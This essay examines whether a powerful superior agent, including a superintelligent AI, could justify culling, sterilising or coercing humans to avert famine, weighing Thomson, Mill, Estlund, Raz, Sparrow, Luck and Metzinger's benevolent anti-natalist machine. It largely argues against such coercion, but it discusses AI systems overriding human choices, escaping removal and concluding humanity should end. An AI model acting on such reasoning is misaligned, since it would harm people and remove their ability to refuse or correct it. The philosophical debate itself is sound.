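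Harris has the two patients answer the obvious objections. They reply that they are as innocent as the donors. People might live in fear of the draw, they say, but the risk of being chosen might be lower than the present risk of dying on the roads, which few people worry about. They also argue that a society that refuses to kill one person has still chosen to let two die. Harris suspects that the only answer to them may be a moral intuition that the lottery is wrong, and he wonders whether we would keep that intuition after visiting a planet where people had adopted the lottery and saved many lives.

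Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, explains more precisely when such a killing might be permissible. A runaway trolley is heading for five track workmen, and a bystander called Bloggs can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks Bloggs may do this if the workmen drew lots for their positions that morning. Before the draw, each of the six had a five-in-six chance of surviving if Bloggs would turn the trolley, and a one-in-six chance if he wouldn't. By the afternoon, the man on the side track will naturally object, but he had the better odds that morning only because Bloggs would turn the trolley even if he later objected.

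This reasoning can extend to a cull. Thomson says that if organ failure struck purely by chance, and people had no special horror of being cut up for their organs, a surgeon could be allowed to kill one person to save five. In our world she forbids it, because healthy people know they are healthy and would only lose by the arrangement. She later changed her mind and argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley, but her earlier account is still about the best justification available to the agent.

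The first difficulty is that people don't all have the same chance of surviving a famine. Thomson imagines workmen called Beam Fitters, who always work alone. Turning the trolley lowers their chances of survival, so they have good reason to object. In a famine, people with money are in much the same position. Suppose the richer half of humanity has a 95% chance of surviving and the poorer half has a 5% chance. The average is still 50%, but a random cull lowers a rich person's chance to 90%. The cull is therefore not in everyone's interest, and the agent is again trading some people's lives for others'.

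Greater intelligence makes it harder for the agent to describe the cull as good for everyone. An agent that could forecast the famine precisely might know who would starve, and would then have to ignore the fact that the other half had nothing to gain from the draw.

It could make better use of that knowledge by drawing lots only among the people who would otherwise starve. Out of every 100 people, 50 would still be certain to survive. The other 50 would have an 80% chance instead of none, and nobody who would have lived through the famine would die. With a fully random draw, about half the people killed would have survived it. Harris considers a similar proposal, to take organs only from patients who are already dying. His two patients object that this treats them as a class whose lives are worth less, because under the general lottery they would no longer be dying anyway. They have a point,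 since the people who would otherwise starve would bear all the risk. Even so, this version of the cull is the hardest to fault, because those killed lose only the time they had left before the famine.

The case for the cull also depends on how likely the famine is. If the agent does nothing and there is no famine, everyone survives. If the probability of famine is *p*, a person's chance of surviving without the cull is 1 − *p*/2, which is lower than the 90% chance they have with the cull whenever *p* is more than 20%. So the cull can improve people's odds even if the famine is unlikely. But an agent that acted on warnings with a one-in-four chance of being right would, three times out of four, kill a tenth of humanity when no famine was coming. Ehrlich was far more confident than that when he predicted mass famines in the 1970s.

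### Would people have agreed?

The agent may say that people would have agreed if it had asked them. Thomson thinks such hypothetical consent doesn't itself justify an act. Suppose a tree has fallen on a man called David, who is unconscious and will die unless a doctor amputates his leg. The doctor may operate because it is good for David, not because he would have agreed if woken. If David is a committed Christian Scientist, who rejects medical treatment on religious grounds, the doctor would be wrong to operate. Many people would object to a cull at least as strongly.

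Unlike humanity, David is also unconscious. Thomson says that if David were awake and thinking clearly, the doctor would have to ask him. She adds that his refusal would be binding even if it came from a passing interest in Christian Science, though she admits she can't explain why. An agent that can calculate everyone's chances of survival can presumably also tell people its plan and listen to their answers.

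The agent might appeal instead to Rawls, who asks which principles of justice people would choose if they were all in an equal position. They might seem likely to choose 90% over 50%. But Rawls uses the agreement to choose general principles, and expects people to reject the principle of utility. He also says that the agreement is purely hypothetical and matters only because it expresses conditions of fairness that we already accept, so it doesn't show that anyone has given permission to be killed.

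Real consent would make a big difference. Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, suggests making Harris's lottery a club that people can choose to join, with both the risks and the benefits limited to members. He thinks a member who understood the terms and lost the draw could hardly complain of unfairness. A famine club would be a harder case. Children can't join, but they will need to eat. People who stay out because they don't believe the forecast may starve. Members who changed their minds after the draw would still have to die for the plan to work, whereas a patient can normally withdraw consent right up to an operation.

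Singer rejects the lottery anyway, because it would encourage people to be careless. Someone who eats too much could get a new heart from a healthier person, and careful people are more useful as donors. Working out who had caused their own illness would mean investigating their diet, driving, work and hobbies. The agent would have the same problem if it culled people at random whenever the world ran short of food. A country that ruined its soil would share the penalty with countries that had looked after theirs, so it would have less reason to be careful.

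### What can the agent say to those it picks?

Some contractualists think each person's prospects beforehand are enough to justify a risky policy. Johann Frick, whose view Rüger discusses, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection, so about a thousand are likely to die. A parent who thought only of their own child would choose the second. Since this is true for every child, Frick thinks we should choose it for all of them, and can tell each one that we did what was best for them at the time.

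Rüger finds this argument appealing but thinks it would justify too much. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the hostage in the one weak box or permanently scars the other 25, leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you must save her, because a death is so much worse than a scar. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of 9.62 if the villain kills one of them and 9.52 if he scars the others, so by Frick's reasoning you should let one die. Rüger doesn't see how making the boxes opaque could make this right.

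His objection applies directly to the superior agent. If better odds for everyone were enough to justify killing, the agent could kill people at random to make the others slightly more comfortable, as long as it avoided finding out beforehand who would die. On most rights views, it also matters that the agent itself kills the people who lose its draw, whereas the children whom Frick's second vaccine fails to protect die of the virus.

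*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a related problem. If a policy is fully justified because it improved everyone's prospects, it is hard to explain why we owe anything to the people it ends up harming. Most of us think we owe them reasonable compensation, but the agent can't compensate those it has killed.

### When rights give way to catastrophe

Few people think rights hold whatever the consequences. Someone who would never kill one innocent person to save five might still think it permissible to kill a few hostages if that were the only way to stop a nuclear attack on a city. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* describes the view that rights hold until enough lives are at stake, and that above this threshold consequences determine what is permissible. Even Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", saying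 in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

A famine that kills 5 billion people is a catastrophe if anything is, but the cull would itself kill a billion. That is one killing for every five famine deaths prevented, roughly the ratio at which most people forbid a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for organs. In the hostage case, a few deaths prevent hundreds of thousands. The agent may be well over the threshold if it depends only on the number of lives at stake, but may not be close if it depends on how many are saved for each person killed. If killing one person to save five is forbidden, it is hard to see why doing it a billion times should make each killing permissible.

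Thomson considers a stricter rule, under which the number of people who would benefit doesn't matter. An agent may infringe someone's claim only if at least one other person would gain much more than the claim holder loses. Since hardly anyone can gain much more than a life, the claim not to be killed would be as strong as a claim can be. She doesn't object to how strictly the rule protects the surgeon's patient, but she doesn't insist that her readers accept it.

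Thresholds also look arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, one more person wandering into danger can make a forbidden killing permissible. But any exact voting age looks arbitrary too, and people who reject thresholds have to choose between letting a city burn and allowing the surgeon to operate. I think it is more plausible that rights can be overridden at some point than that they never can.

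None of this helps an agent that only wants to raise people from 4 to 7 or 9. People at 4 are poor and often hungry, but their lives are worth living, and no catastrophe is coming that could override their rights. An agent that relies on a threshold therefore needs a forecast of mass death, not just hardship.

### Is there really no other way?

Even where rights can be overridden, the agent may do a serious harm to prevent a worse one only if nothing less harmful would work. Harris's two patients accept this condition, and he says they would be delighted if artificial organs made the lottery unnecessary.

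The philosopher Mary Midgley (1992), in *Beasts Versus the Biosphere?*, defends culling some animals so that the rest live better. When deer, elephants or rabbits are destroying their habitat, managers may face a choice between two evils. If they do nothing, all the animals there will suffer, including the ones doing the damage. If they cull, they do something bad in itself, and may encourage others to kill with much less excuse. Midgley complains that almost all hunting is now called culling. But she thinks it is fanatical to ban culling whatever the alternative, and that only people who don't grasp how bad the alternatives are could support such a ban.

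Midgley's defence of culling depends on managers having looked hard for an alternative and found none. She was doubtful about contraception, which in 1992 seemed to require regular dosing and close monitoring, and might change how a herd behaved. She could just about imagine using it on elephants, but not on rabbits or mice. Contraceptive vaccines have since removed some of her doubts, and most of her doubts never applied to humans, who can take contraceptives themselves. Midgley also thinks we should be more reluctant to cull elephants than deer, and deer than rabbits, because individuality matters more in the lives of social and intelligent animals. Someone who accepts her case for culling deer should therefore require a much stronger case before accepting a cull of people.

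The one-in-ten plan has trouble meeting the condition even on its own figures. Killing a tenth of the population frees about a tenth of the food. If that would keep the other nine tenths alive, cutting everyone's ration by a tenth would usually do so too. Someone who needs 2,100 calories a day would get 1,890, which is unpleasant but rarely fatal. The cull could be necessary only if people were already so close to starvation that a slightly smaller ration would kill huge numbers, or if the food couldn't reach them.

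A superior agent would find it hard to justify a cull by saying that food is too difficult to distribute. To carry out a fair lottery, it would have to find a billion people in every part of the world and kill each of them painlessly, and an agent that can do that can probably deliver food to them. It should also be good at growing food and at persuading people, and since it is supposed to want nothing for itself, it can hardly object to the expense.

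Intelligence doesn't guarantee power. An agent that arrived a month before the harvest failed, with only a painless poison, might have no option but to cull. But that emergency differs from the one in the argument, where the agent sees the famine coming generations ahead.

The same condition applies differently to each of the agent's possible methods. Thomson holds that the worse an act is for someone, the stronger their claim against it. By that standard, killing is the hardest to justify, because it takes away everything in the rest of a person's life. Sterilisation leaves people alive but may take away something they want more than almost anything else. Forcing a reversible contraceptive on people takes away their choice to have children for as long as it lasts, which for a woman in her late thirties may amount to sterilising her.

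The methods also differ in how far the agent can undo a mistake. If harvests turn out better than it expected, it can remove an implant, and people can still have children. It can apologise to someone it has sterilised and pay them, as Denmark is now paying women in Greenland, but it may not be able to give them a child. It can do nothing for someone it has killed. Killing's one advantage is speed, which matters only in a sudden famine.

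Offering people contraceptives they are free to refuse infringes nobody's claims, and the agent could begin at once. If too few people accepted, it could improve the contraceptives, pay for schools, or show people how it had arrived at its forecast. It would have to try all of this before it could truthfully say that force was the only option left.

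## Does knowing better give a right to coerce?

Suppose the superior agent has offered everyone contraceptives, paid for schools and published its forecast, and many people still want more children than the land will feed. One couple want four. The agent knows, and has explained to them, that they will go hungry in old age if they have four children but not if they have two. They still want four. May it sterilise one of them after the second birth, for their own sake?

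People have often claimed a right to decide for others because they knew better. Parents claim it over children, doctors used to claim it over patients, and empires claimed it over the peoples they conquered.

### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the actor believes it will benefit them.

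Sterilising the couple for their own sake meets all three conditions. So would secretly putting a contraceptive in their water, since people can't consent to something they don't know about. Culling or sterilising people for the sake of others fails the third condition, so a defence of paternalism can support the agent's case only when the people culled or sterilised would themselves benefit.

### The damaged bridge

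John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

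Soft paternalism would let the agent interrupt people who have never heard of the coming famine, but the couple have heard of it. They are like a man who knows that the bridge is damaged and crosses it anyway because his family is on the other side.

Dworkin also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Someone who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float has made a mistake about facts, and a weak paternalist would restrain him. A weak paternalist would not restrain someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, but a strong paternalist might. If the couple want four children only because they wrongly expect four to support them in old age, their mistake is about facts. If they want four because they love raising children, and accept the hunger, only a strong paternalist would stop them.

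People can be properly informed about the agent's forecast even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it, though the agent might argue otherwise. A patient can make an informed decision about a drug without understanding its chemistry, as long as she knows what will probably happen if she takes it and if she doesn't. Similarly, the agent can tell the couple that they will probably be hungry from about age 65, and show them how its earlier forecasts turned out.

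### Mill's rule and its exceptions

Mill sets out his harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859). He says that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for using force on him, only a reason to argue with him or beg him to stop. Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that Mill's "one very simple principle" is at least two. The first is that preventing harm to others can justify force, and the second is that a person's own good never can.

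A superior agent might therefore appeal instead to the harm that the couple's extra children would do to others. Mill gives this argument some support late in *On Liberty*, where he says that having more than a very few children in an overpopulated country seriously wrongs everyone who lives by their labour, because it lowers wages. He thought a state could legitimately forbid people to marry unless they could support a family, but he was discussing marriage laws rather than surgical sterilisation.

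Mill was a utilitarian, so he needed to explain why forcing people to do what is best for them doesn't produce the best results. Part of his answer was that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than officials do. That doesn't help the couple, since the agent knows better than they do. But Mill also thought that a person's way of life is best for them partly because it is their own. This reason does help the couple, because the agent can't make a way of life their own by choosing it for them, however well it chooses.

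Mill made two exceptions to his rule against coercing people for their own good. The first was for children and others who still need care. The second was for what he called "backward states of society", where he considered despotism legitimate "in dealing with barbarians, provided the end be their improvement". Mill had spent his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India and stood to benefit from the second exception. A superior agent could easily decide that the same exception applies to humans.

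But the exception depends on whether people can learn, not on how they compare with their ruler. Mill says it ends as soon as people can improve through "conviction or persuasion", and he thought every nation he was concerned with had reached this point long ago. People have reached it if an agent can explain a forecast to them and sometimes change their minds. The despot must also aim to improve those he rules, and must succeed. Culling and sterilisation fail this condition because neither makes people better at running their lives.

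### Conly and the smokers

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, rejects Mill's rule. If a friend is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he won't believe you when you tell him, you should grab his arm. She thinks much of life is like this, because we make predictable mistakes that defeat our own aims, and information often doesn't prevent them. She would ban cigarettes. About a fifth of American adults still smoked when she was writing, although they knew the dangers and most probably wished they didn't.

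Conly would allow a coercive law only if it passes four tests:

- The activity it prevents really does conflict with people's own long-term aims, and not just with aims that others would like them to have.
- The law works.
- Its benefits are greater than its costs, including the psychological costs.
- No other measure would achieve the aim more efficiently.

New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants easily passes this test. These fats cause heart disease, and hardly anyone can taste the difference when cooks use something else. The city first asked restaurants to stop using them, but that achieved nothing. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to less than 2%.

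Sterilising the couple would probably fail the first test, because raising children, unlike eating trans fats, is one of the most common long-term aims. Conly can't understand why anyone would want to collect licence plates, but she would let them do it. By the same reasoning, the agent should let people have four children even if it can't understand why they would prefer that to having enough to eat. Some people have more children than they want, and an unplanned birth defeats their aims as smoking does. But they are the most likely to accept a contraceptive voluntarily, so the agent has little reason to force them. A cull would also fail the first test, except perhaps for someone in unbearable pain who wanted to die.

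Conly also denies that her argument favours rule by an elite. All humans reason badly in similar ways, so she thinks these weaknesses don't justify giving one group power over the rest. She wants an elected government that passes laws for everyone, itself included. But a superior agent might not have these weaknesses, and then this reason for denying it power would not apply. Conly could still say that any government is dangerous without elections and openness. Her four tests would still apply, but they don't settle who should judge whether they are met.

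### Is the agent insulting people?

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism insults its target. On her account, a paternalist replaces someone's judgement with their own, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide, because they think their own judgement or ability is better. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives the example of Angus, who is trying to give up smoking. His brother Malcolm doesn't trust him to succeed, so he goes round the local shops every morning and buys up Angus's favourite brand. Malcolm has violated none of Angus's rights and may well have helped him, but he has treated him like a child.

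On Shiffrin's account, paternalism can be insulting even when the paternalist really does know better, as we assume the agent does. This is because a paternalist can fail to respect not only a person's ability to judge but also their right to make the decision. A brilliant financial adviser who secretly moves a client's savings has wronged the client even if the savings grow.

Fox agrees that paternalism is disrespectful but denies that it is a special kind of disrespect. He thinks it is often less blameworthy than other kinds because the paternalist cares about the person. Malcolm can at least say that he did it for Angus. Not everyone who tries to make people better off has this excuse. Fox imagines an impartial utilitarian who interferes in people's lives to maximise total happiness, and who might make you happier without caring about you at all.

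A superior agent that sterilises people to raise a welfare total is much like this traveller. It would have the excuse only if it cared about each person it sterilised, and it could hardly offer that excuse to people it had killed for the benefit of others. Taking someone's life or their chance to have children is also wrong mainly for reasons other than the insult. Shiffrin's account is more useful for explaining why small, kindly interferences are wrong when they do no other harm.

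### Are humans like children?

A parent doesn't need a toddler's agreement to take a knife away, and taking it doesn't insult anyone. If humans are to the agent as toddlers are to parents, perhaps the agent doesn't need human agreement either.

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles people of average intelligence to restrict the choices of people with mild intellectual disabilities. If the reason is only that they are more intelligent, a gifted minority would be entitled to restrict everyone else. Few people accept this. A more plausible reason is that some people can't make certain decisions well enough to be safe. On that view, anyone who can make them well enough has the right to do so, even if someone else would make them much better.

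Wikler noted that how much ability people need depends on how complicated their society is, and that average people have arranged society to suit themselves. A superior agent could run the world in a way that no human could cope with, and then point out that humans were incompetent, even though it would be responsible for much of that incompetence.

Competence also depends on the task. Humans may be bad at managing a whole planet's soil and climate, and they might be wise to ask the agent for help. But a couple can still be competent to decide how many children to have, because they know what a child is, what hunger is, and roughly how much of each they are choosing.

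Children also differ from the couple in that they grow up. Parents make decisions for a child partly so that she can later make her own, and as an adult she can judge whether they did it well. Humans will never grow into superior agents, so the agent's guardianship would have no natural end.

Guardians have limited powers even over children. In 1975 an English mother wanted doctors to sterilise her 11-year-old daughter, who had a disability, and the girl's paediatrician agreed. The judge, Rose Heilbron, refused because the girl would probably be able to decide for herself when she was older. In 1986 Canada's Supreme Court went further and ruled that courts could never authorise the non-medical sterilisation of someone unable to consent. The House of Lords disagreed the following year and allowed the sterilisation of a 17-year-old, but only after hearing that she would never understand how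 sex leads to pregnancy. The couple do understand this. And no court would let a parent kill one healthy child to leave more food for the others.

The couple can also ask how sure the agent is, point out that it has forgotten the fish in the river, offer to have three children, or say that they understand everything and still refuse. After that, the agent can no longer say that it is only protecting them from something they haven't thought about.

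### Aristotle at Valladolid

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow others' reasoning but couldn't deliberate for themselves, so they were better off with a master, much as tame animals are safer under human rule. In his view, a master rules chiefly for his own benefit and the slave benefits incidentally, whereas a father rules his children for their good. Aristotle also admitted that natural slaves are hard to recognise, because nature tends to give them strong bodies and free men upright ones but often fails to do so.

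Eighteen centuries later, Spain's rulers had to decide whether this applied to the peoples of the Americas. In 1550 Charles V called theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly make war on American Indians before preaching to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated the *Politics* into Latin and had never been to the Americas, argued that it could. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar and former bishop, argued against him. Las Casas had once held Indians as forced labourers himself, but had since spent decades campaigning against such treatment.

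Sepúlveda gave four reasons for conquering the Indians. He argued that they were barbarians who needed wiser rulers, and said they were to the Spanish as children are to adults. They practised idolatry and human sacrifice, which he considered crimes against nature. He also argued that conquest would save the people they would otherwise sacrifice, and that it would make the Indians easier to convert to Christianity. He believed conquest was for the Indians' own good and that they would come to see this.

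Las Casas first rejected the claim that the Indians could not govern themselves, since they had cities, laws, schools and skilled crafts. He accepted that some people might fit Aristotle's description of natural slaves, but thought they were extremely rare and that Christians should treat even them with love.

Sepúlveda's argument about human sacrifice was harder to answer, because it concerned protecting some Indians from others. He claimed that Indians had been sacrificing 20,000 people a year in New Spain. Las Casas said the number was under 50, which was probably far too low. He also argued that a war would kill many more innocent people than it saved, and that people could not be expected to abandon their religion because soldiers told them to. The judges never published a joint verdict, and both men thought they had won.

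The superior agent differs from Sepúlveda, who was badly wrong about the people he wanted Spain to rule, and whose side stood to gain land and labour. The agent, by assumption, is right and has nothing to gain. Las Casas defended the Indians partly by pointing to how skilled and civilised they were, but that argument would not protect humans from a being that really did surpass them. In his last years, he also made an argument that doesn't depend on any such comparison, writing that the king of Spain could rightfully rule the Indians only if they freely agreed to it.

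### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund defends democracy without denying that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the step from "I know what should be done" to "I should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent.

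He doesn't mean that nobody can ever answer it, as he says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan has a point, since a majority can be both ignorant and cruel.

Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, so his answer doesn't rest only on there being more of us. A properly run trial is fairly good at finding the truth, and people can see that it is, so its verdict binds them even when it is mistaken. Someone who happens to know that an acquitted man is guilty still may not lock him in a cellar. A superior agent that overrules people because it has the right answer acts like this vigilante.

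Estlund thinks that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, though it need not be acceptable to unreasonable people, such as those who are vicious or believe that their race should rule others. So even if the pope had direct access to God's will, governments could not justifiably coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has it. The couple could likewise say that they can reasonably doubt that the agent knows better.

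But a superior agent might be able to remove reasonable doubt about some things. If it forecast every harvest correctly for fifty years, it would be unreasonable to deny that it was an expert on harvests. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports that critics question whether Estlund's approach rules out every kind of government by experts. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, one of these critics, argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that it doesn't. Still, being an expert on harvests doesn't make the agent an expert on how much hunger is worth accepting for a third child, and reasonable people will still disagree about that.

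Estlund also thinks that a person's refusal, which normally means that others have no authority over them, sometimes doesn't count because it would be wrong to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant tells Joe, an uninjured passenger, to help the wounded after a plane crash, and Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe still has to do what she says, because he ought to have agreed. The agent could make the same argument about people who refuse to limit the size of their families as a famine approaches.

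Some members of the species may have a duty to agree to the agent's plan, but a duty to help doesn't give others a right to use one's body by force. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the operation, and McFall died soon afterwards. Some people think the judge should have ordered it. But anyone who agrees with the judge has a strong reason to reject the agent's plan, because sterilisation is far more serious than donating marrow.

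### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more willing than Estlund to base authority on expertise. He thought an authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already have, such as keeping healthy or not harming their neighbours. If they would act on these reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves, they normally ought to obey. The authority should base its orders on those reasons, and people should follow the orders instead of weighing the reasons again each time.

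Authority of this kind varies by person and by topic. Raz said an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if everyone else was. A superior agent might have authority over nearly everyone on how to grow wheat without having any authority on whom they should marry.

To have authority over the couple, the agent would have to start with reasons that apply to them, such as their own future hunger, the effect on their neighbours, and how much they want a large family. An agent that simply maximised the number of well-fed people would be acting on its own reasons instead of theirs. The agent would also have to consider each couple separately, since an order to stop at two children might be right for this couple but wrong for one with plenty of land.

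Raz added a second condition, that getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself. Someone else might choose a better husband or career for you than you would, but most people think it more important that you choose. Raz gave no complete list of the decisions people should make for themselves, but whether to have children surely belongs on it if anything does, at least as far as the parents' own good is concerned. The effects on other people make this less clear, because a society may have to set some limits, but people could help to make those rules.

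People must also be able to tell that the authority is a good one. Viehoff uses this point to object to rule by experts. We have reason to obey an expert because we judge badly on our own, but if we are equally bad at judging who is an expert, obeying the person we take to be one doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose the couple get 60% of decisions right by themselves. A real superior agent would get 95% right and an impostor 20%, but the couple can't tell which they are dealing with. If each is equally likely, obeying the agent will give them the right answer 57.5% of the time, slightly less often than deciding for themselves. Viehoff thinks that politics is usually like this, because citizens disagree so much about whom to trust. The agent could improve the odds by building a public record of correct forecasts, but not while keeping its plans secret.

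Even an agent that passed all of these tests would have only a right to give orders that people had a duty to follow. Viehoff notes that whether a state may use force is a separate question from whether it has authority. Raz's theory fits an agent that tells people to have fewer children and expects them to listen, but it doesn't fit a cull. A manager who shoots deer, for example, has no authority over them in Raz's sense, because he never gives them an order they could obey.

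### Kind masters

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Some people don't mind the idea, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet".

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *AI & Society* in 2023 that living under the power of far more intelligent machines would be terrible even if the machines were kind. He relied on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please and the other person can't control this, even if they never interfere. A horse whose rider lets it wander isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

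Sparrow thinks a superior agent that meant well would still dominate humans, even if it asked them what they want and listened carefully. A government has to listen to its citizens because they can ultimately remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligent machine, so humans could do nothing if it changed its mind about them.

On this view, the agent's power over people is bad for them even before it sterilises or kills anyone. Sparrow concludes that people shouldn't build such machines. It's less clear what follows for an alien that already exists and can't help being powerful. It could hardly have a duty to become weaker. But Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, and an alien could reduce it by staying away, or by giving people a veto that it had made itself unable to override. With such a veto in place, it could still teach people to grow more food, but it couldn't sterilise those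 who refused.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is also more intelligent and powerful than humans, and nobody can remove him from power. If Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that God doesn't exist. That seems wrong to Luck, at least if God is good, and he makes the same point about kind and highly advanced aliens. He accepts that they would dominate us but denies that we should want to be completely free.

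In Luck's main example, a friendly superintelligence gives humans wonderful technology. They become decadent and fearful, and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. They succeed unless the machine can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks a machine that can stop them is clearly better, although it dominates humans. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us when that is the right thing to do. He finds some support in Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have power over their children because the children would lose too much care and intimacy without it.

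Luck is right that a world with a powerful and good protector could be better than one without it. Most people would want somebody to be able to prevent a genocide. But his example is about stopping people from harming others, which Mill also allowed. The couple aren't planning an atrocity, and people picked for a cull may have done nothing wrong. Luck also says that an interference must be worth the loss of freedom. He would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, but would stop one who burned the child with a cigarette. Having a third child is not much like that kind of abuse. He also says explicitly that he isn't arguing that humans are too immature to govern themselves.

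The comparison with God also gives the agent little justification. Thomas Aquinas thought that God may decide when people die because life is God's gift. The superior agent didn't give humans their lives, so it would need a different reason for taking them. Gheaus wants parents to have no more unchecked power than good care requires. Under the same limit, the agent would offer help and accept refusals.

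Luck's reply therefore supports the existence of a powerful protector much better than it supports culling or sterilising people. It is least convincing where the protector can't undo what it does. According to Pettit, power can be compatible with freedom if the people it affects can effectively challenge its decisions. A couple can challenge a tax on large families and get their money back if they win. But if the agent has sterilised them, they may win too late to have another child. If it sterilised them secretly, they won't know there is anything to challenge.

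## Should humans accept a wiser being's verdict against them?

The couple who want four children can tell a superior agent that it is an expert on harvests but not on how much hunger a child is worth. They could not say this if the agent also reasoned about morality better than any human. Suppose it has understood every argument philosophers have made, corrected their mistakes, and concluded that there should be far fewer humans, or none.

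### A machine that pities people

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligent machine whose makers got everything right. It shares their values, respects their interests and gives them good political advice. Out of compassion, it then becomes an anti-natalist, reasoning roughly like this:

1. It is better than any human at moral reasoning, and humans know this.
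2. Conscious creatures suffer more than they notice, and hardly any of them has a life in which the good outweighs the bad.
3. Preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.
4. Humans can't accept what follows, because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whatever the evidence.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so it is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist.

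Metzinger doesn't say what the machine does next, only that it "decides to act benevolently". Later in the essay he imagines it gently trying to persuade people to let their species end. He points out that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and don't want to kill anyone already alive. He says the scenario is not a prediction and gives it no probability. He wants to show that a machine could conceivably turn against human existence without any fault in its goals.

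The machine's superior moral knowledge consists of understanding people's moral intuitions better than they do. It doesn't include moral facts, because Metzinger doesn't believe there are any. The machine tries to make people's intuitions consistent, but there is usually more than one way to do that. As Nozick's example of the cow and the baseball bat showed, someone whose judgments conflict still has to decide which one to give up.

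The claim about hidden suffering is empirical, and Metzinger says it might be false. In surveys, most people in most countries say they are happy. The machine would reply that they deceive themselves. Psychologists can partly get round this by asking people at random moments how they feel. Debra Trampe, Jordi Quoidbach and Maxime Taquet did so with more than 11,000 users of a phone app, and reported in 2015 that the users felt positive emotions about two and a half times as often as negative ones. The users were volunteers, and few were probably starving. The study also measured how often people felt an emotion, not how strongly, so a month of agony might still outweigh years of mild contentment. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost nobody's life is good on balance.

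The machine has a stronger case about wild animals. A cod lays millions of eggs, and nearly all the fish that hatch die young. Metzinger says that even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", an ocean of suffering creatures would still surround them. But those creatures would gain nothing if humans disappeared, and there might soon be more of them.

The machine gives suffering priority because of a common intuition that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier. That intuition is compatible with counting a unit of suffering as any amount more than a unit of happiness, but the machine needs a weight high enough to put nearly every life below zero. Suppose a life contains 70 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. If suffering counts double, the life is worth 70 − 60, or 10. If it counts triple, the life is worth 70 − 90, or −20.

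Evolution gave animals both a strong wish to live and an aversion to pain. If the machine discounts the wish to live as existence bias because it evolved, it should discount the wish to avoid suffering for the same reason. People do sometimes cling to life when they have nothing left but pain, but the machine can't treat every disagreement as a symptom of bias, because then nothing people said could count against its conclusion.

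People who never exist, such as the children a sterilisation prevents, gain nothing by avoiding suffering. To defend the remaining claim, that never existing is in the interest of future beings, the machine needs some way to compare a person's life with that same person never having lived.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar offered such a comparison in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006).

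| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. Never existing therefore has a real advantage over existing, because it avoids the pain, but existing has no real advantage over never existing, because nobody would have missed the pleasure. It follows that being born harms anyone whose life contains any pain, and Benatar accepts that this includes someone whose life is blissful except for a single pinprick.

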